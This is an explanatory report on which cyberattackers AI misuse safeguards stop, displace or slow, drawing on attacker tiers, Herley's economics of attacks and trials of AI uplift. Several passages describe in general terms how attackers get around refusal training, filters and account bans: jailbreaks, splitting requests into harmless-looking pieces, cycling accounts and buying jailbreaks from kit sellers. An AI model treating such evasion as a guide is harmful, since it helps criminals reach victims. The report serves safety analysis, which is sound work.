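# Which attackers AI misuse safeguards stop, and which they only slow down

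## Attacker tiers, AI uplift and what it means to stop an attacker

Misuse safeguards are the measures that AI companies take to keep people from using their models to do harm. A company trains its model to refuse a request for password-stealing software, filters what users type and what the model writes back, closes the accounts of people who keep trying, and reserves its strongest hacking capabilities for customers whose identity and work it has checked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the term more narrowly, covering only technical interventions against users who try to draw harmful information or actions out of a model. This report uses the wider sense because a ban or an identity check can also turn an attacker away.

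Whether safeguards work depends on the attacker. Suppose one safeguard stops a million people who have never hacked anything, and another delays a single intelligence service by two weeks. It isn't obvious which is worth more. Most of the million might never have managed an attack anyway. The two-week delay might make no difference to the intelligence service, or it might give the target time to repair its software.

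Maia Hamin and Stewart Scott split the worry in two in DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. AI might make skilled attackers better, or it might let in people who could not attack before. In the first case governments have to think about espionage and the security of sensitive systems. In the second the problem is volume, and the question becomes whether ordinary organisations could withstand a surge of mediocre attacks. (Hamin and Scott suspected not, since so many already fall to simple tricks and unrepaired software.)

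In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate expected yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success costs the victim. A safeguard that turns beginners away reduces the number of attackers, while one that delays a state group reduces, at most, how often that group tries.

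### Four tiers of attacker

An attacker tier is a group of attackers with similar skill, resources and aims. Four tiers will do for most purposes.

A *novice* wants to attack somebody but has no working skill or established method, such as someone who asks a chatbot how to read an ex-partner's email. A *kit user* is a criminal who could not build attack tools and instead runs a kit, a ready-made package of them that somebody else sells, rents or shares. A typical kit user sends text messages about an unpaid parcel fee and rents the fake payment page by the month. A *professional crew* can build or adapt its own tools and runs as a business, like the ransomware gangs that lock a company's files and negotiate the price of unlocking them. A *state-backed group* consists of salaried attackers whose employer picks targets for strategic value rather than profit, such as a unit that spends a year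 reading a foreign ministry's mail.

The boundaries between the four tiers are blurry, since a novice becomes a kit user by renting a kit. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, uses a different list of nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. He warns that these categories also overlap, because some criminal groups consist of state hackers earning money on the side. His list includes people who fit poorly into the four tiers, such as a disgruntled employee who may have hardly any skill but already has a login.

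Several estimates of harm use a different scale. The American research institute RAND (2024) created it to grade operations that try to steal a model's weights, the learned parameters that hold its abilities. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level covers all operations up to a certain number of people, length of time and budget, including everything the lower levels can do. The table condenses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), and its last column matches the levels to the four tiers.

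| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to (US dollars) | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | 1,000 | Novices, most kit users |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with their own infrastructure | Several weeks | 10,000 | Kit users with good rented tools, crews on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure | Several months | 1 million | Professional crews |
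| OC4 | A hundred people from several professions, with state resources | A year | 10 million | State-backed groups |
| OC5 | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | 1 billion | State-backed groups, on their few top priorities |

Matching attacker tiers to RAND's OC levels is a matter of judgement, and it is most awkward at the bottom of the scale. The most capable attacker in OC1 knows more than a novice, so novices belong there only because OC1 has no lower limit. Kit users fall across OC1 and OC2, since a rented tool can let someone with OC1 skills get OC2 results. OC3 also includes insiders, whom RAND grouped with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

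RAND's scale also grades operations rather than people, as Murray and colleagues note, so they define an "OC3 actor" as one who would perform at most OC3 operations. They place nine attack scenarios on the scale, from phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) at OC1, through ransomware at OC3, to espionage at OC5. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) created a modified scale, AT1 to AT5, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* for attackers who use AI tools against third parties. They state that their classes are not equivalent to RAND's, although they borrow some of their AT3 probabilities from an OC3 scenario. Comparisons between AT3 and OC3 figures therefore need care.

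### Uplift, and what to measure it against

Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply someone does a task with AI than with the best tools they would otherwise use. It therefore depends largely on how good those other tools are.

Suppose a fraudster wants a thousand fluent messages in Danish, a language he doesn't speak. The job takes him weeks with a dictionary, two hours with a kit's templates and a translation service, an hour with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), and fifty minutes with a company's guarded model. The guarded model saves him weeks compared with the dictionary but only ten minutes compared with the open-weight model, so the company can delay him by only ten minutes if it refuses. The open-weight model is his *substitute*, the best tool he can use in place of the guarded one.

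Substitutes differ between attackers and change over time. A state-backed group may own better tools than anything on sale, so a public model would add little. A novice may not know about open-weight models, in which case his substitute is a search engine, even if better tools are available. When a better open-weight model comes out, every guarded model gives slightly less uplift to the people able to run the new one.

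According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), evaluators mostly use "uplift" to mean any change in human performance that comes from access to AI, while safety researchers use it for gains that create or amplify risk. The paper recommends dropping the label "human uplift study" and specifying the AI system, outcome, population and comparison each time. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), comes close to the safety researchers' meaning. It sets a threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled attacker. The idea of comparing a model with existing tools goes back at least to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which uses "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what existing technologies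 and closed models already pose. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

The choice of baseline can change what an estimate of AI uplift measures. Murray and colleagues compare today's attackers with a world in which attackers have no useful AI. They assume that today's attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either through an open-weight model or by getting around a closed model's safeguards. Their estimates therefore measure how much AI adds to cybercrime when no safeguard works. They don't measure the value of one company's safeguards, because part of that added harm would reach victims through other models even if those safeguards worked.

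### What each safeguard asks of an attacker

Safeguards act at different distances from the model, and it helps to go through them from the inside out.

The first safeguard is **refusal training**, in which the developer trains the model to turn down certain requests, often by having it follow a written set of principles. To get past it, an attacker needs a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets the model to comply anyway. Finding one takes patience, unless the attacker copies a working prompt from someone else. DFRLab notes that code or text that helps a hacker often closely resembles code or text for harmless work, so sometimes an attacker may only have to leave out what it is for.

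**Filters** are programs, separate from the model, that check requests and answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system in which one classifier screens each request and another reads the request and the answer together. Both block and log what they catch, so an attacker has to disguise the answer as well as the question. One way is to split the task into pieces that look harmless, but that requires knowing which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, and a novice usually doesn't.

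**Account monitoring and bans** work across many requests. In the same example, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in a bad enough case is reported to the authorities. An attacker has to spread the work over several accounts, keep finding new phone numbers and payment cards, and risk being identified. The developer also retrains the model and the filters every day on the jailbreaks it has found, so a jailbreak that worked yesterday may not work today. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also look for new kinds of misuse, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude*.

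**Verified access** gives users fewer restrictions after a check of their identity and work. To get it, an attacker needs forged papers, a front company, a verified person's stolen account, or a verified person willing to help. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends that developers decide how widely to share a system based on its capability level, measured on a scale of hacking tasks from those a non-expert could solve to those that take a nation-state.

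**Holding a model back** means the company shares it with no one outside, or with only a few chosen organisations. An attacker must then steal the weights, the threat RAND designed its five levels to address, or wait for another developer to release a comparable model.

Nearly all of these add *friction*, meaning time, money or risk, without making misuse impossible. Clymer and colleagues turn friction into a formula. Let a novice send $Q$ requests a day to an unguarded model. After $r$ requests, which take $r/Q$ days, the attempt has some chance $p_{\text{pre}}$ of success. Safeguards add $E(r)$ days of hunting for jailbreaks, so that

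$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

A novice who keeps going has the same chance of success but reaches it later. If an attempt needs 60 requests at three a day, it takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 40, the novice reaches the same chance on day 60, and anyone who gives up after a month falls short. The other main input to the estimate is therefore experts' guess at how long people are willing to keep trying.

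The calculation covers only people with little or no relevant experience and less than 30,000 dollars. It assumes that they send the same requests in the same order, only more slowly, and never switch tools. With a large enough $E(r)$, the formula therefore implies that users of the guarded model do worse than people with no assistance. A sensible attacker would switch away from the guarded model long before that point.

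### Stopped, displaced, slowed or unaffected

A safeguard *stops* an attacker who gives up or fails because of it. For example, someone trying to get into an ex-partner's email gives up after three refusals because they don't know where else to look.

A safeguard *displaces* an attacker who moves to a substitute. The fraudster with the Danish messages loses his account, installs an open-weight model and has his thousand messages an hour later, and the victims notice no difference. The safeguard's effect is the difference between the two tools, which may be a ten-minute delay or something large if the substitute is poor.

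A safeguard *slows* an attacker who spends the extra time and money to keep using the same model. For example, a ransomware crew might split its programming work into a dozen harmless-looking requests, buy a few accounts and finish a week late.

Safeguards leave some attackers *unaffected*. A state-backed group that writes its own tools may never send the AI company a request, and an attacker whose kit contains no AI loses nothing when the company tightens its chatbot's rules.

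A long enough delay can amount to a stop. A week's delay stops a crew that wants to exploit a software flaw due to be patched within days, but it hardly matters to a group that plans to stay in a ministry's network for years. Whether an attacker is stopped or only slowed depends mostly on what the attack is worth to them compared with the money and effort each route takes.

AI companies can easily count the requests they block and the accounts they close, but these counts don't measure protection. A thousand blocked requests might come from a thousand novices who each tried once and gave up, or from ten members of a crew who each tried a hundred times and got what they wanted on the next attempt, which is far worse. The count tends to rise with persistence, so attackers whom the safeguard merely slows are overrepresented, while those it doesn't affect don't appear at all. A fraudster who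 goes elsewhere after a refusal looks the same in the records as a novice who gives up. Some of the blocked requests will also come from students and security staff doing legitimate work. Counts of banned accounts are misleading too, since one crew can go through a hundred accounts.

Better evidence would track attackers rather than requests. Anterola and colleagues argue that the decisive question is whether safeguards reduce access for the kinds of attacker who drive the expected harm. They say answering it would take an audit of information that a company has and outsiders mostly lack, such as how often identity checks pass the wrong person, how often monitoring misses misuse, and how many verified accounts fall into other hands. Even a perfect audit would cover only that company's model. Finding the attackers who moved elsewhere would also require studying kit markets, open-weight models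 and, ultimately, victims.

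## How costs and profits decide who attacks whom

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of the math for what an attack is worth to an attacker, years before criminals used AI models. He started from the puzzle that most people ignore most security advice, yet most of them come to no harm.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that internet attackers have to choose their targets because there are far more users than attackers. The internet had about two billion users when he wrote, so even two million full-time attackers would have had a thousand users each. He assumes that attackers who want money choose by profit. Textbook computer security has trouble explaining these choices because it imagines one determined attacker trying every trick against one defender, who must block everything, and Herley objects that this cannot be everyone's situation.

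### Average gain and average cost

Herley's first condition is that an attack has to pay on average:

$$E\{G\} - C > 0$$

Here $E\{G\}$ is the expected gain from an attempt, averaged over successes and failures, and $C$ is the cost of the attempt, including finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Suppose a trick earns 500 dollars when it works, works once in a hundred tries and costs 10 dollars a try. It brings in an average of 5 dollars a try, so it loses money, even though anyone who falls for it looks like an easy victim.

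Attacks also differ in how their costs grow. A *scalable attack* is one where reaching twice as many people costs far less than twice as much:

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N)$$

where $N$ is the number of people attacked. Spam is the usual example, since the second million emails cost almost nothing once the first million have gone out. In a *targeted attack* the cost grows in proportion to $N$, because each victim takes separate effort. Herley puts into this group phishing emails that draw on research about the recipient, and the scam in which a "friend" writes that he is stuck in London without money. Anything that needs a few minutes of a person's time per victim belongs there too. People see scalable attacks every day, but only a minority of the possible kinds of attack are scalable.

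According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), Herley told a workshop that when costs grow this slowly "you attack everyone as often as possible." A targeted attacker can't do this because each victim takes individual effort. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares the two using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it reached 350 million people for that amount. An attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim reaches 386 people for the same money.

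To match the spammer she has to succeed more often or take more from each victim. Write $Y$ for the share of attacked people who succumb and $V$ for the average amount taken from each of them. She needs

$$N_{\text{targ}}\,Y_{\text{targ}}\,V_{\text{targ}} \;\ge\; N_{\text{mass}}\,Y_{\text{mass}}\,V_{\text{mass}}.$$

An attacker who tailors her messages succeeds more often, but that alone doesn't make up for reaching far fewer people. In one early experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a tailored one, a 4.5-fold improvement. If a spammer reaches 100,000 times as many people, she has to take about 22,000 times as much from each victim to earn as much. She can do that only if a few people are worth vastly more than the rest and she can tell who they are. Wealth is distributed roughly that way (only 1.8% of Americans have more than the average),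 so she targets the few and leaves everyone else to the spammers.

### Choosing targets

Herley calls a target *viable* if the attack would work on them and the attacker could get more money out of it than it cost, so being rich isn't enough to make someone a good target. The attacker can't see viability directly and has to judge it from signs such as a job title, a postcode or a reply to an email.

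Let $d$ be the share of the population that is viable. Let $tp$ (the true positive rate) be the share of viable people whom the attacker picks out, and $fp$ (the false positive rate) the share of everyone else whom he picks out by mistake. In a population of $N$ he attacks $d \cdot tp \cdot N$ viable people and $(1-d) \cdot fp \cdot N$ others. If he needs a success rate of at least $T$ to break even, then for small $d$ and $T$

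$$\frac{tp}{fp} \ge \frac{T}{d}.$$

Herley works through a case with one viable target in 10,000 and an attacker who needs one success in 20. Then $T/d = 0.05/0.0001 = 500$, so whatever signs he goes by must be 500 times commoner among viable people than among the rest. In a city of a million people, 100 would be viable. Say his signs pick out 50 of them. At one success in 20 he can afford 1,000 attacks, so he may wrongly pick at most 950 of the other 999,900 residents, which is less than one in a thousand. (The exact ratio here is 526, because the short formula drops terms that hardly matter when $d$ and $T$ are small.)

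That is a very good test by the standards of other fields. Herley compares it with mammograms, which find about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients. Reaching that ratio of 14.5 took decades of work on millions of cases. The attacker's problem is harder than the doctors', because he needs to know the signs of a good victim to find victims, and he learns those signs from past victims.

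The attacker can pursue only near-certain prospects, but then he misses most of the viable people. Herley gives an example in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* where a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. The attacker in it would rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, his most profitable strategy attacks 82% of the viable people. If one in a hundred is viable, it attacks 34% of them, so a tenfold drop in viable people reduces the number of victims 24-fold. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the journal version of his earlier paper, Herley lists as a key insight that a tenfold drop in the density of profitable targets generally leaves the attacker more than ten times worse off.

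"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" is about the old email scam that offers a share of a fortune and later asks for fees to release it. In a collection of these emails that Herley examined, 51% placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% elsewhere in West Africa, though by then most readers took the word "Nigeria" as a warning. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but once somebody replies, a person has to keep up the correspondence, perhaps for weeks. That work is wasted if the target backs out before paying. An absurd email puts off nearly everybody who would back out later, so most of the work goes into people who might pay. A more believable email would bring in more replies and probably more victims, but less profit.

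There is also a condition under which choosing stops mattering. If $G$ is the net gain from a viable target and $C$ the cost of attacking anyone, it pays to attack everybody when

$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}.$$

If 1% of people are viable targets, an attacker must gain at least 99 times the cost of an attempt from each of them to avoid a loss. When an attempt costs almost nothing, a few viable targets are enough.

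The reasoning above concerns averages, but a small operator may run out of money before its results approach the average. Suppose each attempt costs 20 dollars and one in a thousand succeeds. An attacker with 10,000 dollars can make 500 attempts, and has about a 60% chance of spending it all without a success. Poor attackers therefore have to be more selective than rich ones, even when the same scheme would be profitable for both in the long run.

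### Where all the attacks go

Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio applied this to ordinary users in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Estimates at the time put the share of users who lose control of an account at under 5% a year, although in one survey 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. In the version that appeared as a book chapter, Florêncio and Herley (2013) write the expected profit of an attack on $N$ people as

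$$U = (1 - P_{\text{caught}})\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,G_i \;-\; C(N),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ succumbs, $G_i$ is the gain if they do, and $P_{\text{caught}}$ is the chance that a bank or other provider blocks the fraud afterwards. The sum runs over everybody the attacker tries. One person's weak password adds a single term to it, and the attacker doesn't know which term it is.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank account that holds 100 dollars and has the owner's dog's name as its password. Suppose 1% of people choose such a password, 1% have their dog's name somewhere a program can find it, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. The attack then opens one account in a million. If a hundred criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each makes an average of a millionth of a dollar per person attacked. Nobody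 bothers, and the dog owner is safe, largely because other people chose different passwords. Florêncio and Herley describe these careless users as free riders on everyone else's effort.

Criminals may also ignore a workable attack because they have a better option. Researchers had found a way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without the right PIN. The attack might have been profitable, but Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use it, since the same terminals accepted American cards, which didn't have that protection.

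### Turning access into money

Herley thinks that getting into a bank account is often the easy part of stealing from it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief who has somebody's password needs a *money mule*, a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Mules often don't know what they are part of, and each lasts for one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. A gang with a million bank passwords can empty only as many accounts as it has mules for. Herley thinks this is why stolen logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

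Other kinds of access were worth even less. Criminals who installed software on other people's computers earned $100 to $180 per thousand machines in rich countries, or under 20 cents each. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million.

These prices are old, and ransomware has since removed the need for money mules by having victims make the payment themselves. Even so, attackers can gain access to a huge number of computers and earn very little. The 2017 ransomware attack WannaCry, which the United States attributed to North Korea, infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than 4 billion dollars in losses. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), about 250,000 dollars reached the attackers' Bitcoin address. The victims lost about 16,000 times what the attackers collected,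 so profit may be a fair guide to who attacks but a very poor guide to how much damage they do.

How much an AI safeguard prevents depends a good deal on which step limits the attackers. If gangs already hold more passwords than they can use, better phishing emails add little to bank fraud, so a model that refuses to write them doesn't prevent much. A model would add much more by helping with the slow part, such as recruiting money mules or keeping up hundreds of scam conversations at once.

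### Adding a safeguard to the sums

A safeguard is one more cost. Call it $s$, the amount an attacker has to spend each month on jailbreaks, fresh accounts and lost time in order to keep using a guarded model. Let $A$ be the attacker's monthly profit with the guarded model before paying $s$, and $B$ the monthly profit with the best substitute. The attacker can pay up, switch or give up, and picks the largest of

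$$A - s, \qquad B, \qquad 0.$$

The safeguard slows the attacker if $A - s$ is largest, displaces them if $B$ is largest, and stops them if both are below zero. It doesn't affect an attacker whose $B$ was already higher than $A$, because they never used the guarded model.

The figures in this table are invented, in US dollars a month, with $s = 500$ for everybody.

| Attacker | $A$ | $A - s$ | $B$ | Best choice | Result |
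|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 200 | −300 | −100 | 0 (give up) | Stopped |
| Kit user | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,800 | 2,800 (switch) | Displaced |
| Professional crew | 60,000 | 59,500 | 40,000 | 59,500 (pay) | Slowed |

The novice and the kit user both leave the guarded model because it is worth only 200 dollars a month more to them than their next best choice, and the safeguard costs them 500. The novice's next best choice is to give up, while the kit user's is to use a slightly worse tool.

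In general, an attacker stops using the model when $s$ is greater than $A - \max(B, 0)$, the model's uplift measured in money. The safeguard can't cost the attacker more than this uplift, because the attacker can always leave. The crew's uplift is 20,000 dollars, so a company would have to make misuse forty times as expensive before the crew left, and the crew would then switch to a substitute that earns it 40,000 dollars. As long as $B$ is positive, no safeguard on this one model can stop the crew from attacking.

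Now suppose somebody releases a free open-weight model that raises the novice's $B$ from −100 to 150. The best of −300, 150 and 0 is 150, so the safeguard no longer stops the novice. It displaces them, and costs them 50 dollars a month compared with having no safeguard at all. Nothing about the guarded model has changed. (Whether such releases do more good than harm overall is a separate question, which turns on defenders' gains as well.)

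If the police closed every kit market and the kit user's $B$ fell to zero, the best remaining choice would be the 2,500 dollars from the guarded model, so the kit user would return to that model and pay for the jailbreaks. Stopping this person requires both closing the kit markets and having a safeguard that costs more than 3,000 dollars a month to get past.

The rule assumes that attackers know their own $A$ and $B$, but they act on estimates, which can be far off. In one of Herley's examples, a criminal overestimates the density of victims tenfold, the payoff fivefold and his own skill at picking targets, and ends up with nearly 7,000 times less than he expected. A novice like him may keep paying $s$ for months before he finds out that the attack is unprofitable.

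### What cheap AI changes

Herley's view that most people are safe because they aren't worth the trouble of attacking depends on human labour being expensive. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models remove that protection. Attackers used to have to choose between concentrating on one valuable target and using a generic attack on millions, and Carlini and colleagues expect models to let them do both.

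Researchers compared a language model with a conventional scanning tool on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was right. The language model found more than 600, with over 95% right. Without human help, a model also found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use and a keyword search would struggle to find. Reading all the emails with the cheapest suitable models of early 2025 cost about 60 to 100 dollars, or 40 to 67 cents per person's mailbox. The conventional tool cost 1.50 dollars in total.

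Using a model to read victims' mailboxes is still strictly a targeted attack, because reading two mailboxes costs twice as much as reading one. But most attacks also have a fixed cost $F$ for tools and preparation, so the total cost is $C(N) = F + cN$, where $N$ is the number of victims and $c$ is the cost per victim. When $c$ is small enough, most of the total is fixed, so adding victims raises it only a little, as in a scalable attack. For example, suppose $F$ is 10,000 dollars, an invented figure. If a person spends an hour on each mailbox at 7.25 dollars an hour, going from 1,000 victims to 2,000 raises the total cost by 42%. If a model reads each mailbox for 50 cents, the total rises by 5%.

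This kind of tailoring is still too expensive for the cheapest mass attacks. The spam campaign earned about 0.0008 cents per email, so even a 4.5-fold increase would have added less than 0.003 cents per email. In early 2025, having a model just read one email cost several times that. But prices have been falling fast. Carlini and colleagues note that a small model of the time already beat the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of its price.

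They make a similar argument about software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left obscure programs alone. If a model can find the easy flaws in thousands of small programs, attacking them becomes profitable.

When attempts are cheap, attackers also have less need to choose their targets. Suppose a successful attack yields 2,000 dollars. If each attempt costs 20 dollars, attacking everyone pays only when about one person in a hundred is a viable target. At two cents an attempt, one in 100,000 is enough. The scammer no longer needs an absurd opening email to keep timewasters away, because each one now costs only two cents. Many of the free riders Florêncio and Herley describe also lose their protection. A program that can look up a million dogs' names for almost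 no money could make the dog's-name attack profitable.

But attackers still have to get the money out, and they compete with one another. If the same cheap method is open to everyone, more criminals target the same victims and each takes a smaller share, so profits may fall while the number of attacks rises. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a model's mistakes spoil 10% of the attempts, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That holds for a criminal who can try millions of strangers, but someone attacking a single company that watches its network also risks getting caught with every failed attempt.

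The early evidence fits the idea that AI spreads first where labour was the main cost. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research papers and incident reports and found that criminals were already using AI against people on a large scale, in phishing and impersonation. Most AI attacks on software had so far appeared only in research. Talking to victims had been the expensive part of a scam, whereas good tools for attacking software were often already for sale.

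### Who loses their protection

Companies can be free riders too. Murphy and Stone call a firm "trailing-edge" if it invests little in security, runs old software and is slow to fix it. A British government survey they cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. Neglecting security was partly reasonable for these firms, because there were far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, and a company without obvious wealth could expect to be left alone.

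Big firms can be trailing-edge as well. In March 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, received a warning about a flaw in its software and repaired most of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Years earlier an internal audit had recommended automatic updates and a complete inventory of the company's systems, and Equifax had done neither.

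Murphy and Stone expect AI to put more such firms in danger for three economic reasons. An attacker can hand much of the work of a break-in to AI, so one person can run many attacks. People without training can attempt attacks that used to require a computer science education. And an attack run by AI may show fewer of the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify culprits, so fear of prison deters fewer people. They also expect attackers to turn a published flaw into a working attack sooner, which gives slow companies less time to fix it.

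The argument rests on an assumption, stated in a footnote but not examined, that attackers can get a model that will help them or trick a guarded one into helping. Safeguards affect whether that is true. They may also matter most for unremarkable, poorly defended companies, because attacking them is only slightly profitable and a modest $s$ can erase the profit, though a cheap enough open-weight model would restore it. A bank with millions to steal is worth attacking either way.

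Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a reason for calm, at least for companies that can afford several layers of defence. Suppose a break-in has to get past $n$ separate defences, each of which fails with probability $p$, and the company faces $N$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

If ten defences each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets past them all is about one in a thousand. Eight or nine more such defences would offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. Each added defence multiplies the attacker's work, so defenders can keep up with exponential growth in attacks by adding defences at a steady rate. In another version of this calculation, attackers learn from their failures, but each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. In that case, 15 defences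 that each take about 20 attempts to break keep the chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds below 5%.

The same formula gives much worse results for a trailing-edge firm. If the firm has two of those defences instead of ten, a single attempt in a year has an 18% chance of getting through. With ten attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 87%, while for the firm with ten defences it rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. Lohn also assumes that the defences fail independently. In a badly run company they often won't, because one stolen administrator's password can get an attacker past several at once. His result therefore fits fairly well with Murphy and Stone's, since layers of defence work and the firms that Murphy and Stone worry about lack them.

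### Skill, and attackers who don't need a profit

The invented table gave every attacker the same $s$, but $s$ falls with skill because getting around a refusal takes knowledge that a novice lacks. The stakes usually rise with skill, and both effects make the crew harder to deter than the novice.

Unskilled attackers can also lower $s$ by paying someone else to get around the safeguard. If a kit seller spent 5,000 dollars a month on jailbreaks and accounts and spread the cost over 200 renters, each would pay 25 dollars. The kit user in the table would then earn 2,975 dollars with the guarded model, more than the 2,800 from the substitute, and the safeguard that had pushed them to the substitute would now barely slow them down. Herley suspected that much of the profit in cybercrime goes to those who build criminal infrastructure and sell it to others, which would make such a service profitable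 to provide.

Whether a safeguard's cost to attackers grows with volume matters as much as how large that cost is. A jailbreak is a one-off cost that an attacker can spread over a million messages. Account bans can add a cost that grows with the number of messages. If a fresh account costs 5 dollars and survives for 1,000 messages, each message costs half a cent more, around 600 times what the spam campaign earned per email. Herley recommends this kind of defence in general, because any cost that grows with the number of victims undermines a scalable attack. Such defences do little against a crew that sends forty carefully written messages to forty finance directors.

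The profit condition doesn't apply to some attackers. Florêncio and Herley leave out anyone moved by jealousy, revenge or curiosity, and anyone who knows the victim. A jealous ex-partner attacks one person, has no trouble choosing the target and doesn't need to turn an inbox into cash. The victim is back in the textbook situation, where the weakest password matters and other people's good habits don't help. In the three-way rule, $A$ is then the value the ex-partner places on reading the inbox, which outsiders can't estimate well. The safeguard may still stop an unskilled ex-partner, but the reason would be a high $s$ rather than a lack of profit.

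Florêncio and Herley also leave out state-backed groups. Such a group gets its targets from its employer, doesn't need money mules, and can fail for a year without going bankrupt. It still compares tools by speed and risk of exposure, so a safeguard may slow it down or push it to use its own model. It rarely gives up (the zero in the rule) unless its employer loses interest in the target.

Carlini and colleagues judged in May 2025 that models would add little for groups that already had the resources they needed, and that models were then worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. AI agents have improved greatly since then. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* describes an attack on about 30 organisations, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Anthropic estimated that AI had automated 80 to 90% of the work. Even a government has limited skilled staff,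 and a model that does most of their work lets them attack more targets at once.

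## Trials of AI help for novices and for skilled people

Carlini and colleagues' view that models add little for well-equipped groups was a judgement, as are most claims about how much AI helps attackers. Better evidence comes from trials that give people attack tasks, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. The usual task is a *capture-the-flag* challenge (CTF), in which people try to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and read a secret string of text, called the flag. The exercise is legal because the system is meant to be attacked, and easy to mark because anyone who can read out the flag has broken in.

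### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run a randomised controlled trial of AI help for attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on 157 people, half with AI and half without, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. They ranged from novices to "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

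The AI group used leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbots suggested what to do, but participants had to run the commands, read the errors and decide what to ask next.

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them as three *attack chains*, each a series of questions that leads to a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5 points.

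Most of these gains were not statistically significant, meaning that gaps of that size could easily arise by chance even if AI made no difference. As a rough illustration, suppose half the participants were novices and all of them tried the easiest chain, so that about 39 had AI and 39 did not. If 20% finished without AI, the completion rate with AI would have to be about 20 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. In this example, the gains for novices and technical participants would have to differ by about 30 points to show that novices gained more, because both gains are uncertain. In the trial, they differed by 13. The trial therefore can't rule out either a large benefit to novices or no benefit.

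Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences aren't statistically significant either. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group slower, so 2.2 may be too low.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would have made every step easier. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. For example, a novice who has never examined a remote machine can ask a chatbot which command to type, and within minutes has a result and a reason to continue. The chatbot can help less when an exploit later fails with an obscure error, because it has only the information the novice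 thinks to provide.

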